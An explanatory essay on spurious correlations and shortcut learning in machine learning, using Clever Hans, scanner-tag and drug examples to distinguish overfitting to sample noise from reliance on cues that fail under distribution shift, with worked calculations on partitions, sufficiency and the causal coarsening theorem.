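# Spurious correlations that vanish at test time, and whether refining a rule on an insufficient partition overfits

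## What are partitions, spurious correlations and overfitting?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the data and the right answer that holds during training but weakens or disappears once the system is in use. A system that relies on such a feature can score very well in training and fail afterwards. Researchers often illustrate the problem with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic in 1904.

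Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who had spent years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and pieces of carrot. The horse answered by tapping a hoof. He seemed to add, read numerals, spell, and work out the weekday of a date, and he did it for strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. A commission of thirteen men investigated that September and found no tricks. Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who ran the experiments, gives the fullest account of what came next in *Clever Hans* (1911), first published in German in 1907.

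Pfungst varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse, Hans, could see the questioner. When Pfungst held up number cards that no person present could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the card. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the totals were known. When Hans wore large blinders, he was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst could not classify another 11 trials because the horse kept straining to look round. An earlier set of trials with smaller blinders was less clear, with 39 of 108 trials doubtful and 72% of those doubtful trials correct. Pfungst remarks that anyone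 who counted the doubtful trials as blinded would have concluded that Hans did not need to see anyone.

Hans needed to see the questioner's head move. After posing a problem, the questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly and involuntarily, and Hans stopped. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14.

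His explanation of how the horse learned this is a plausible reconstruction. The pins, balls and spoken numbers changed between lessons, and the "one constant element" was the teacher's final movement. Hans got his carrot when he stopped on it. As he improved, von Osten grew less tense and the movement shrank, until even a circus manager watching for signals missed it. On this account, more training made Hans better at reading an ever smaller movement but taught him no arithmetic.

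This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The *training data* are the examples a learner learns from, here von Osten's lessons. The *label* is the right answer to an example, here the correct number of taps. A *core feature* is one whose relation to the label holds both in training and at test, such as the numbers in the sum. A *cue* is a feature whose association with the label in training disappears or changes at test, such as the head jerk. The *spurious correlation* is the association between cue and label in the training data. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that relies on the cue instead of the core feature, here "tap until the head comes up".

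*Held-out data* are examples that the learner did not train on, and their source matters. A *same-source held-out set* comes from the same distribution as the training data and includes the cue. Visitors who asked Hans new questions ran roughly this test, since they knew the answers and moved their heads much as von Osten did. Hans did well with some of them. A *cue-removed test* uses unseen examples in which the cue is absent or carries no information about the label. Pfungst ran such a test with hidden cards and blinders, and Hans failed it.

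*All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a paper on clinical speech recordings, uses "Clever Hans effect", after the horse, for strong model performance that comes from unintended features correlated with the labels. It cites work in which some models classified COVID-19 from chest X-rays just as well after researchers had covered the lungs. The effect is also easy to produce deliberately. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers added a cough to every utterance labelled "happy" in a collection of emotional speech. The AUC for detecting happiness, which is the chance that the model ranks a random happy utterance above a random other one, rose from 0.761 to 0.943 on a recording session that the model had not trained on. This rise makes sense only if the test session also contained the coughs, so the higher score was a same-source score that largely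 measured cough detection.

### Partitions and sufficiency

A simplified version of Hans's situation shows exactly why he could not do better once the head jerk was gone. Suppose a horse can see the questioner's head but cannot read. A card shows either 4 or 8, and the questioner either has or has not seen it.

| Situation | Card | Has the questioner seen it? | What the horse can observe | Right answer |
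|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | yes | head jerk at the fourth tap | 4 |
| B | 8 | yes | head jerk at the eighth tap | 8 |
| C | 4 | no | no informative jerk | 4 |
| D | 8 | no | no informative jerk | 8 |

A *partition* divides all possible situations into groups, or *cells*, and the learner cannot tell apart situations in the same cell. This horse's partition has three cells: A alone, B alone, and C together with D. A partition is *sufficient* if all situations in the same cell have the same right answer, or the same chance of each answer being right. The horse's partition is insufficient because C and D share a cell but need different answers. If the teacher always knows the card, though, the lessons contain only A and B, and the horse's cells are adequate for those two, so no lesson could have exposed the fault.

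*Refinement* means making a rule more detailed. A learner can do this by keeping its cells and fitting the answer in each one more closely, or by splitting a cell. If situation C makes up 60% of the trials in the merged cell, the best rule for that cell is to tap 4 every time, which is right 60% of the time, and further practice cannot improve on it. A horse that learned to read would split the cell, separating C from D, and be right every time. But a split helps only if the answers differ between the new cells. One critic was sure that the secret lay in von Osten's slouch hat, but splitting the merged cell by whether the questioner wears a hat would, in the long run, leave the same mixture of 4s and 8s in both new cells.

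R. A. Fisher introduced the term "sufficient" in statistics in 1922. A statistic is any quantity computed from data. According to *Sufficient Statistics*, a page of research notes last updated in April 2025, a statistic is sufficient if, once it is known, even the original data can add nothing about the unknown parameter. For three tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient for the bias because the order of the tosses adds no information about it. The number of heads partitions the eight possible sequences into four cells, for zero, one, two or three heads. The lecture notes *Sufficient Principle, Minimal Sufficient Statistics* (2020) describe sufficient statistics as partitions of the set of possible samples, and the minimal sufficient statistic as the coarsest partition that is still sufficient.

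For a learner, the unknown thing is the label of the situation in front of it. Write X for the situation, Y for the label and c(X) for the cell into which the situation falls. The partition is sufficient when, for every situation x that can occur and every label y,

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Y = y | c(X) = c(x)).

The equation means that once the cell is known, the finer details of the situation add no information about the label. The equation fails in the horse's merged cell, where the chance that the answer is 4 is 1 in situation C and 0 in situation D, but 0.6 given only the cell. "Insufficient partition" is not an established technical term. Here it means only a partition for which the equation fails.

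If a learner could observe every difference between situations, it could always get a sufficient partition by giving each distinct situation its own cell. Similarly, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sufficient statistic* notes that the complete set of observations is trivially sufficient. But very fine cells each hold few examples, perhaps one or none, and answers learned from so few examples depend a good deal on chance.

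### Two senses of overfitting

Overfitting in the narrow sense means fitting that sort of luck, the accidents of a finite sample. Suppose 4s and 8s are equally common in the merged cell, and that in ten practice trials the questioner wears the hat three times and the card is an 8 each time. With a fair shuffle, three hat trials will all show an 8 one time in eight. A learner that adopts the rule "hat, so tap 8" is right on all three practice trials with the hat. On new trials with the hat, from the same courtyard and the same pack of cards, it will be right about half the time. More data would fix this, because the coincidence would disappear in a larger sample.

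The head jerk was not that kind of coincidence, and more lessons would not have removed the correlation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the distinction explicit. It defines "overfitting features" as those that give correct output on the training examples but fail on new examples from the same distribution. "Shortcut features" succeed on both and fail only when the distribution changes. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the researchers broke the link between position and shape, because it had learned to classify by position. Classifying by shape would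 also have worked on the training set, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and his colleagues point out that no test on images from the same source can tell these three rules apart.

Many researchers use "overfitting" more loosely, for any rule that does well in training and badly in use, whatever the reason. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, say it is normal to describe a model as overfit when it relies on correlations that fail at test time, and they do not require the test data to come from the same source as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise lists overfitting among the results when one shortcut dominates learning.

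Whether refining a rule on an insufficient partition overfits depends on which sense of overfitting is meant. Hans overfit in the broad sense but mostly not in the narrow one, because his rule carried over to new questions and even to new people, as long as they knew the answer and he could see them. Narrow overfitting produces an *estimation gap*, which is training accuracy minus accuracy on a held-out set from the same source. Reliance on a cue produces a *shift gap*, which is same-source accuracy minus accuracy on a test with the cue removed. Someone who knows only that a model "overfits" may well collect more data of the same kind, which is the right response to narrow overfitting, as with the hat, but does not help when the model relies on a cue like the head jerk.

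### What makes a correlation spurious?

The word "spurious" is also used loosely, and here researchers disagree about the meaning, often without noticing. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other, and they go together by chance or because a third thing drives both. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers on machine learning and found that researchers mostly use other criteria. Some call a correlation spurious if it is irrelevant to the task, some if it fails to generalise to other data, some if a human would not use it, and some if using it does harm, through unfair treatment or worse performance for some groups of people.

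In many cases all the criteria apply at once. Bell and Wang discuss a model that was supposed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had learned to find a metal token, which technicians place at the edge of the picture, a little differently in each hospital. The token does not cause pneumonia, has no bearing on the diagnosis, is a poor guide in a new hospital, and could lead to a patient's harm. But a correlation can also meet only some of the criteria. The range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so their correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable, and a model that predicted one from the other might do fairly well. A reliable correlation can also do harm. In online posts, mentions of minority groups go with abuse quite reliably, because those groups attract so much of it,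 and an abuse filter that uses this correlation will penalize harmless mentions of them.

In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) formally define a spurious correlation as the association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. The attribute does predict the label in the training data, or no model would learn to use it, so "non-predictive" must refer to another setting, where the prediction fails. They describe such a setting elsewhere, when they say that these correlations tend to change as real-world data shift. They also sort examples into groups by the combination of label and attribute. Pictures of cows and camels on grass or sand, for example, form four groups. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. If nearly all the cows in the data stand on grass, a model that relies on the background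 may have high average accuracy and still get most cows on sand wrong.

Ye and colleagues count sampling noise among the sources of spurious correlation. That would make the hat spurious as well as the head jerk, and blur the line between the two senses of overfitting again. It seems better to call the hat an "accident of the sample" and to call a correlation spurious when it really holds in the source of the training data but weakens or breaks at test, since this meaning bears on why a high score fails to last. Anyone who calls a correlation spurious in this sense has to say which test situations they have in mind. The head jerk, for example, was an excellent guide to the answer whenever the questioner could do the sum. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify the test situations, and that requiring a correlation to hold in every possible setting would make all correlations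 spurious.

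## How can a correlation matter only because the observation is too coarse?

Suppose a learner has to decide from a chest scan whether a patient needs treatment. The label Y is 1 if the patient does and 0 if not, and half of the patients do. Y always equals the core feature C, which is 1 when the lung has a lesion and 0 otherwise. Each scan also has a tag S in the corner, which is 1 for the portable scanner and 0 for the fixed one. At the training hospital, S equals C in 90% of cases, because severe infection causes lesions and also puts patients in intensive care, where the staff use the portable scanner. At the test hospital, the staff use whichever scanner is free, and S equals C in 50% of cases, the rate expected by chance.

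A thousand training scans would look like this:

| | Portable scanner (S = 1) | Fixed scanner (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, needs treatment | 450 | 50 |
| No lesion, needs none | 50 | 450 |

If the images are blurred so that the lesions disappear but the tags stay legible, the learner's partition has two cells, one for each tag. The portable cell contains 450 patients with lesions and 50 without, and the other cell contains the reverse. The best available rule is to treat everyone with the portable tag and nobody else. It is right for 90% of patients at the training hospital, including new ones, and for 50% at the test hospital. A learner with sharp images can use the lesions instead and be right for 100% of patients at both hospitals.

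The blur leaves the correlation between tag and label exactly as it was, but makes it worth using. All 500 patients with a lesion need treatment, the 50 from the fixed scanner as much as the 450 from the portable one, so the tag adds nothing once the learner has seen the lesion. In symbols,

P(Y = y | C = c, S = s) = P(Y = y | C = c).

The usual phrase for this is that C *screens off* S from Y. A partition by lesion alone is therefore sufficient, even though it discards the tag.

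Mutual information, written I(Y; S), measures the difference as the average number of bits by which learning S reduces the uncertainty about Y. Before the learner sees anything, the uncertainty is one bit, as for a fair coin. After it sees the tag, one label has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so I(Y; S) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Once the learner has seen the lesion, no uncertainty remains for the tag to reduce, so I(Y; S | C) = 0.

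The zero applies to a learner that already makes full use of the lesion, which a real learner may not do even with sharp images. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on images of stars and moons, and it classified them by position even though the shapes were clearly visible.

Often only some of the images are bad. If the blur hides the lesion in a random fifth of the scans, the best training rule uses the lesion where it is visible and the tag elsewhere. This rule scores 98% at the training hospital and 90% at the test hospital. If the blur affects a share b of the scans, the two scores are 1 − 0.1b and 1 − 0.5b, so the shift gap is 0.4b. Because the training score drops so little, it is unlikely to make anyone suspicious.

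### When the core feature does not settle the label

With sharp images, the tag is worthless only because the lesion completely determines the label. Suppose instead that the label is the result of a later biopsy, which the lesion matches 75% of the time and the tag matches 90% of the time. Suppose also that, among patients with the same biopsy result, the tag is no more likely to be wrong when the lesion is misleading than when it isn't.

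The tag and the lesion now disagree in 30% of training cases. The tag is right and the lesion wrong in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. When they disagree, the tag is right three times out of four, so the best training rule follows the tag. This rule scores 90% in training, while following the lesion scores 75%. At the test hospital, where the tag is random, the same rule scores 50% and the lesion still scores 75%. I(Y; S | C) is now 0.41 bits instead of zero. Colored MNIST, a benchmark of tinted handwritten digits, has this structure.

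A learner that relies on the tag here is not wrong about its training data. Sharper images would not stop it from relying on the tag, because the lesion was already clearly visible.

If the lesion were more reliable and matched the biopsy 95% of the time, it would be right about twice as often as the tag when the two disagreed. The best yes-or-no rule would then ignore the tag, but the best probability estimates would still use it. When lesion and tag agreed, the learner would give its answer a 99.4% probability, but only 95% of those answers would be right at the test hospital.

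In the biopsy case, the observation is still too coarse in one sense, because a learner that could see the tissue under a microscope would not need the tag. "Too coarse" therefore has to mean too coarse for this label, and the missing detail may lie outside the picture. The correlation matters only because of coarseness if observing some further feature of the situation would screen off the cue from the label. Sometimes no such feature exists. If the doctors who wrote the labels had let the tag influence them, the tag would be among the causes of the label, and no closer look at the patient would make it redundant.

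### Common causes, selection and chance

The scanner tag is correlated with the lesion because the infection leads to both. Such a common cause, or *confounder*, is probably the most familiar source of spurious correlations, but the way data is collected can also create them. Suppose there are 400 patients, 100 for each combination of lesion and tag, so that the two are unrelated. An archivist then discards every scan that has neither a lesion nor a portable tag. Among the remaining 300 patients, all those with a fixed-scanner tag have lesions, compared with half of those with a portable tag. The fixed-scanner tag now looks like a sign of disease, and adding more scans under the same policy won't change that, but the correlation disappears at any hospital that keeps all its scans.

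Chance correlations, like the one with the questioner's hat, fade as the sample grows, but they are easy to find in a small one. Given ten scans and 1,000 yes-or-no features set by coin tosses, there is about a 62% chance that at least one feature matches all ten labels. If one does, a learner that searches for the best feature will find it and score 100% in training.

Budhathoki, Boley and Vreeken (2020), in *Discovering Reliable Causal Rules*, distinguish confounding, which they call the structural problem, from overfitting, which they call the statistical one. They want to find rules, such as "dosage of at least 450", that would bring about an outcome if someone acted on them. The estimated effect of a rule varies a great deal when few cases fall under it or few fall outside it. A search through a huge number of rules for the largest estimate therefore mostly finds extremely specific or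 extremely general rules whose estimates are high by chance. To counter this, they score each rule by a cautious estimate, based on a confidence interval, which approaches the true effect as the data grow. This does not correct for confounding, so they also compare cases within groups.

### How merging cells can reverse an association

Budhathoki and colleagues illustrate confounding with a drug. Men recover more often than women, with or without it, and are also more likely to take it. The drug can then look effective in the whole population without helping either sex. It can even look effective when it does harm, as in these invented counts for 200 patients:

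| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 of 80 (75%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Women | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Everyone | 62 of 100 (62%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Among men, those who took the drug did worse than those who did not, and the same is true among women. But in the two groups combined, the drug seems to nearly double the recovery rate. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, occurs because 80 of the 100 patients who took the drug were men, and most men recovered with or without it.

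A learner whose observation leaves out the patient's sex has only the bottom row to go on. As a forecast, the bottom row is perfectly good for new patients from the same source, where taking the drug remains a sign of being a man. It breaks down when doctors start to give the drug to men and women alike. To estimate what happens then, one averages the recovery rates within each group, weighted by the size of the group in the population:

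P(recovery if given the drug) = P(man) × 0.75 + P(woman) × 0.10 = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 42.5%.

The same calculation for patients who don't take the drug gives 50%. In the scanner example the cue stopped working at test time, but here its correlation with recovery reverses, so a rule that predicts recovery from the drug would do worse than guessing.

The finer table is not always the one to trust. Budhathoki and colleagues rule out controlling for anything that the variables in the rule affect. Smoking may affect blood pressure, for example, so comparing smokers and non-smokers with equal blood pressure could hide some of smoking's harm. Splitting by sex is safe in the drug example because the drug does not change anyone's sex. The counts alone can't show which variables affect which, and the researchers admit that in practice a set of control variables will rarely include every confounder.

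### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

The features discussed so far already had names, but a learner that starts from pixels has to work out which differences between images matter. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) studies this problem by comparing two partitions of the same set of images.

In one example, two hidden coins determine what an image contains. The image has a vertical bar if the first coin lands heads, and a horizontal bar if the second does. An observer then may or may not respond to the image with a certain behaviour. The behaviour is more likely when the image has a horizontal bar. The first coin landing heads also makes the behaviour more likely, but not through its effect on the image. Vertical bars are therefore correlated with the behaviour, but adding one to an image doesn't change how likely the behaviour is.

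The table illustrates this with invented probabilities. The middle column gives the chance of the behaviour when the coins produced the image, and the last column gives it when an experimenter put the image there without changing the coins.

| Image | Produced by the coins | Put there by an experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.6 | 0.75 |
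| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The experimenter's figures are averages over the first coin. With no horizontal bar, the chance is 0.1 if that coin landed tails and 0.4 if it landed heads, which averages to 0.25 whether or not the experimenter draws a vertical bar.

Two images i and j are in the same cell of the *observational partition* if they predict the behaviour T equally well, so that P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j). They are in the same cell of the *causal partition* if they have the same effect on T, so that P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)), where "man" stands for manipulating the pixels while leaving everything else as it was. With the numbers above, there are four observational cells and two causal ones, one for images with a horizontal bar and one for images without. Each causal cell consists of two whole observational cells, so the causal partition is a *coarsening* of the observational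 one, meaning that it merges cells without splitting any.

Chalupka and colleagues prove that for almost all probability distributions that give rise to a particular observational partition, the causal partition is a coarsening of the observational one. "Almost all" here means all except a set of Lebesgue measure zero. The exceptions exist, but they take up no volume in the space of possible distributions, just as a line takes up no area in a plane.

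An exception is easily built by setting the chances for "vertical bar only" and "horizontal bar only" to 0.5 each. The two kinds of image then predict the behaviour equally well, so they share an observational cell. Their effects still differ, at 0.3 and 0.7, so the boundary between the causal cells divides that observational cell. Changing either chance from 0.5 to 0.501 breaks the tie, and the theorem's conclusion holds again. The proof generalises this by showing that two images can tie in prediction while differing in effect only if the underlying probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation. Because some choices of the probabilities violate this equation, its solutions have zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of images, so all the exceptions together also have zero volume.

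How reassuring this is depends on the data. An exact tie would be an unlikely coincidence unless someone designed the system to have one, but near-ties are hard to distinguish from exact ties. Telling 0.5 from 0.501 with any confidence would take roughly two million images of each kind. A learner that estimates the observational partition from a few thousand images may well merge cells that the theorem assumes are separate.

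Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, give a version of the theorem in which "almost all" refers to a different family of distributions. They fix the causal partition and the partition that reflects how the confounder produces the inputs, and let the rest vary. They also extend the theorem to continuous outcomes by binning them. Their informal summary reverses the result by describing the causal partition as the finer one, but their formal statement correctly describes it as a coarsening. They also point out that a coarsening need not be much coarser, since every causal cell contains a single input if every input has a different effect.

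The vertical bar, like the tag in the blurred scans, is informative only because the learner's observation is too coarse. Even a perfectly sharp image can leave out part of the situation that produced it, and here it leaves out the first coin. If the learner could see the coin, the coin would screen off the vertical bar from the behaviour, just as the lesion screened off the tag. The two examples have this in common even though the learner with blurred scans had too few cells and the learner in the bar example has twice as many as it needs to predict what a manipulation will do.

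The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed. If every image in an observational cell has the same effect, an experimenter can test one image per cell and apply the result to the rest. For the bars, that means four experiments instead of one for every possible arrangement of pixels. Chalupka and colleagues tried this on simulated images of bars with random noise. They trained a small neural network on the resulting causal labels and had it alter images just enough to switch the behaviour on or off. At first, almost 40% of the alterations failed. The researchers then checked the altered images against the true model, added them to the training data with correct labels, and repeated the process. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed, and the network was changing the horizontal bar and leaving the vertical one alone. Evidently the network needed examples made to expose its errors as well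 as correct causal labels.

Another experiment used photographs of handwritten digits, and people judged whether the altered images had turned into a different digit. The error again fell over successive rounds. This is weaker evidence about spurious correlations because people had assigned the original labels by looking at the images, so no hidden common cause could mislead the network. The bar experiment did have a hidden common cause, but the researchers built the simulation to fit the theorem's assumptions. It shows that the method can work when those assumptions hold, but not how often they hold outside a simulation.

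Even with the correct causal partition, a learner can assign the wrong probability to each cell. Chalupka and colleagues describe an image that is either all black or all white, with a hidden cause that affects both the image and the behaviour. The observational and causal partitions are identical, with one cell for each colour, but the observed frequencies still misstate the effects. The same can happen in the bars example. If the two coins landed the same way 80% of the time, the behaviour would occur with 84% of images that have a horizontal bar, although its probability after a manipulation would still be 75%.

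*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extends the theorem to cases where the effect, too, has to be pieced together from raw measurements. In its simulation, 100 neurons responded to 10,000 images. Horizontal bars tended to trigger a pulse in half of the neurons, and vertical bars tended to trigger a rhythm in the same half. The other half often fell into a rhythm unrelated to the images. The algorithm recovered the four kinds of image and the four kinds of response, and ignored the irrelevant rhythm, but it used experimental data. Observational data alone cannot, in general, determine the causal partition, so researchers also have to experiment on at least one member of each observational cell.

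They also assume that the raw measurements do not already combine things with different effects, and they call it an open question what happens when they do. The blurred scans violate this assumption. An experimenter who picked one patient with a portable tag, found a lesion, and labelled the whole cell accordingly would be wrong about a tenth of the cell at the training hospital and about half of it at the test hospital.

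### How much error merged cells force

*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general lower bound on such errors, though it addresses a different problem. The paper is about language models that reuse the same internal components, called experts, at several steps of a computation, and about when the result of a step can be predicted from a compressed summary of the model's state. If two states share a summary but lead to results a distance d apart, any predictor that sees only the summary must be off by at least d/2 for one of them, because it gives the same answer for both states and no answer can be closer than d/2 to both results.

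Suppose two patients in the blurred-scan example have the same tag, but one needs treatment (1) and the other doesn't (0). Any single prediction for both is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. This bound holds at both hospitals and for any amount of training data, because it doesn't depend on how many patients of each kind there are. For the same reason, we can learn little from it about average performance, and Wang and colleagues warn that the average error can still be small if merged cases are rare.

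They also prove an average version, in which the counts do matter. The smallest possible mean squared error equals the variance of the result within each cell, averaged over the cells. At the training hospital, 90% of the patients with a portable tag need treatment, so the best prediction for that cell is 0.9 and the smallest error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the other cell, 10% need treatment, so the smallest error is also 0.09. More scans from the same hospital can bring a learner closer to 0.09 but not below it.

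At the test hospital, half of the patients in each cell need treatment, and the bound rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A learner that still predicts 0.9 for the portable tag and 0.1 for the other has a mean squared error of 0.41. The excess of 0.16 is the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.5, and it comes from relying on the tag. A learner given the information that the tag had become useless could avoid this excess by predicting 0.5 for everyone. The remaining 0.25 comes from the coarse observation, and no rule based only on the tag can avoid it.

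Some variance within a cell does not come from merging, as Wang and colleagues point out, because some results are random however much one knows. In the biopsy example, a learner that sees both lesion and tag in training still has an error of about 0.08. A better observation could reduce that error only if something in the patient determines the biopsy result in advance, and the training scores would be the same either way.

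## Does refining a rule on an insufficient partition overfit?

A learner that sees only the scanner tag can do no better than to treat exactly those patients with the portable tag. It can refine this rule in three ways. It can keep its two cells and estimate more precisely what share of patients in each need treatment. It can split the cells by something irrelevant, such as a serial code printed on each scan. Given sharper images, it can also split them by whether the lung has a lesion, which is the distinction its partition lacks.

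In this example, only the split by serial code overfits in the narrow sense of fitting accidents of the sample. The split by lesion repairs the rule. Better estimates improve the rule for new patients at the training hospital, but they can make it worse at the test hospital. Suppose a learner with few scans estimates that patients with the portable tag have a 70% chance of needing treatment and everyone else has a 30% chance. After more scans, it changes these estimates to 90% and 10%, the correct figures for the training hospital. Its mean squared error on new patients there falls from 0.13 to 0.09. At the test hospital, where the tag carries no information, the error rises from 0.29 to 0.41. It rises because the learner relies more on a correlation that holds only at the training hospital, not because it fit noise.

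### Why a split never raises the training error

Suppose the learner answers by majority vote, giving each cell the label that is most common among its training cases. If a cell contains a patients who need treatment and b who don't, the vote is wrong for the smaller group, so it makes min(a, b) errors. Now split the cell in two, with a₁ and b₁ patients in one part and a₂ and b₂ in the other. Then

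min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) ≤ min(a₁ + a₂, b₁ + b₂),

because the left side can't exceed a₁ + a₂ and can't exceed b₁ + b₂ either. The learner could always give both new cells the old answer, and the vote changes an answer only where this reduces the number of errors.

A similar result holds for the lowest error that any rule could achieve on the training distribution. If a patient in the cell needs treatment with probability p, the best single answer is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). Let the split send a share w of the cell's patients to a new cell with probability p₁ and the rest to one with probability p₂, so that p = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂. Then

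w min(p₁, 1 − p₁) + (1 − w) min(p₂, 1 − p₂) ≤ min(p, 1 − p).

This is because min(p, 1 − p) is concave. Its graph is a tent with its peak at p = 1/2, and a straight line between any two points on it never passes above it. The two sides are equal when p₁ and p₂ lie on the same side of 1/2. For example, splitting a cell with a probability of 0.9 into halves with 0.85 and 0.95 leaves the lowest error at 10%, because the best answer is the same in both halves. Splitting the cell by lesion gives probabilities of 1 and 0, so the lowest error falls to zero.

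Neither inequality guarantees the learner's accuracy at test time. The first applies only to the cases the learner took its answers from. The second applies to the best answer for each cell, which the learner has to estimate from fewer cases as the cells get smaller. Even if the learner found all the best answers, they would be the best ones only for the training hospital.

### Overfitting to coin flips

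Refining a partition can raise training accuracy even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose 1,000 cases with labels set by coin flips are divided evenly into cells, and the rule predicts the majority label in each cell. Expected accuracy on new cases is 50% however many cells there are, but expected training accuracy rises from 54.0% with 10 cells to 62.3% with 100 cells and 100% with 1,000 cells, where each cell contains only one case.

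For an even number n of cases per cell, the expected training accuracy is

1/2 + C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The vote is right for whichever label is more common, so its accuracy is 1/2 plus the average distance of the number of heads from n/2, divided by n. That average distance is n × C(n, n/2) / 2^(n+1). With 10 cases per cell, C(10, 5) is 252, and 252/2,048 adds 12.3 percentage points to the 50%.

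For large cells, the excess is close to 0.4/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases per cell. The excess depends on the size of the cells, not on whether they merge situations that need different answers. Every partition is sufficient here, because each label has a probability of 1/2 whatever else one knows about the case. A learner can therefore overfit in the narrow sense even on a sufficient partition.

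### The two gaps in the scanner example

Suppose that each scan has one of 500 serial codes, assigned without regard to the patient, and that each code appears once with each tag among the 1,000 training scans. Splitting the two tag cells by code gives 1,000 cells of one scan each. The same codes appear again at test time. The table compares this split with the original tag rule and with a split by lesion. The same-source held-out set contains new patients from the training hospital, and the cue-removed test set contains patients from the hospital where the tag is random.

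| Rule | Training accuracy | Same-source held-out accuracy | Cue-removed accuracy | Estimation gap | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag only | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 40 points |
| Tag split by serial code | 100% | 82% | 50% | 18 points | 32 points |
| Tag split by lesion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The 82% comes from comparing a new patient with the single training patient in the same cell. Each has a 90% chance of needing what their tag suggests. The stored answer is right if both patients fit the tag or neither does, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. At the test hospital, the new patient's need is unrelated to the tag or the code, so any stored answer is right half the time.

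The estimation gap is the drop from the first column of accuracies to the second, and the shift gap is the drop from the second to the third. The tag rule has no estimation gap but a large shift gap. Splitting by code creates an estimation gap. It also shrinks the shift gap, but only because the rule becomes less accurate at the training hospital. A small shift gap is therefore a good sign only if accuracy on the cue-removed test is high.

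More scans from the training hospital close the estimation gap. Pestov (2022), in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error*, gives a formula for how quickly this happens. Let p be the probability of one of the two labels in a cell, and let L(p, n) be the expected error on new cases when n training cases vote. For one case, L(p, 1) = 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.1. For an odd number n = 2k + 1,

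L(p, n) − L(p, n + 2) = C(n, k) (2p − 1)² p^(k+1) (1 − p)^(k+1).

The right side is never negative, so two more votes in the same cell never raise the expected error. As the number of scans per cell increases from one to three, five and seven, accuracy on new patients at the training hospital rises from 82% to 87.8%, 89.3% and 89.8%, while training accuracy falls from 100% to 91.0%, 90.2% and 90.0%. At seven scans per cell, the estimation gap is about a quarter of a point.

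Accuracy at the test hospital stays at 50% throughout. The shift gap, as defined here, widens from 32 points to almost 40 because the extra scans restore the learner's accuracy in reading the tag.

The split by lesion works so well partly because it leaves at least 50 training scans in each cell. If the learner split by tag, code and lesion together, it would have 2,000 cells for 1,000 scans, and half the cells would be empty. If it tossed a coin for the empty cells, it would be right for 91% of new patients at the training hospital and 75% at the test hospital. That is better than the tag rule at both hospitals, but well short of the 100% that splitting by lesion alone would give.

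Splitting by the core feature can also leave every answer unchanged. In the biopsy example, the tag predicts the label better than the lesion does, so the majority label in every cell still matches the tag after a split by lesion, and the rule does no better at either hospital.

Refinement thus overfits in the narrow sense when it leaves too few cases in a cell to determine the best answer. If the cells are well filled but the answers depend on a cue, it overfits only in the broad sense. It repairs the rule when it separates situations that need different answers and leaves enough cases in each new cell to determine the best answer. The training score can't distinguish a repair from narrow overfitting, since the splits by code and by lesion both raise it from 90% to 100%.

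### Is the shift gap a kind of overfitting?

There is a good case for calling the shift gap overfitting. In both kinds of failure, a rule scores well on the data used to build it and badly in use, and many researchers already use the word for both. One can also treat the training hospital as a sample of one from a population of hospitals. The link between tag and lesion is then an accident of which hospital the learner got, much as the coin flips were accidents of which cases it got. If the tag matched the lesion 90% of the time at one hospital and 10% at another, equal numbers of scans from the two would show no correlation. On this view, more data would close the shift gap, as long as it came from more hospitals.

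The argument against calling this refinement overfitting is that a learner can rely on a cue and still do well on new examples from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define shortcuts and overfitting separately. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes shortcut features similarly.

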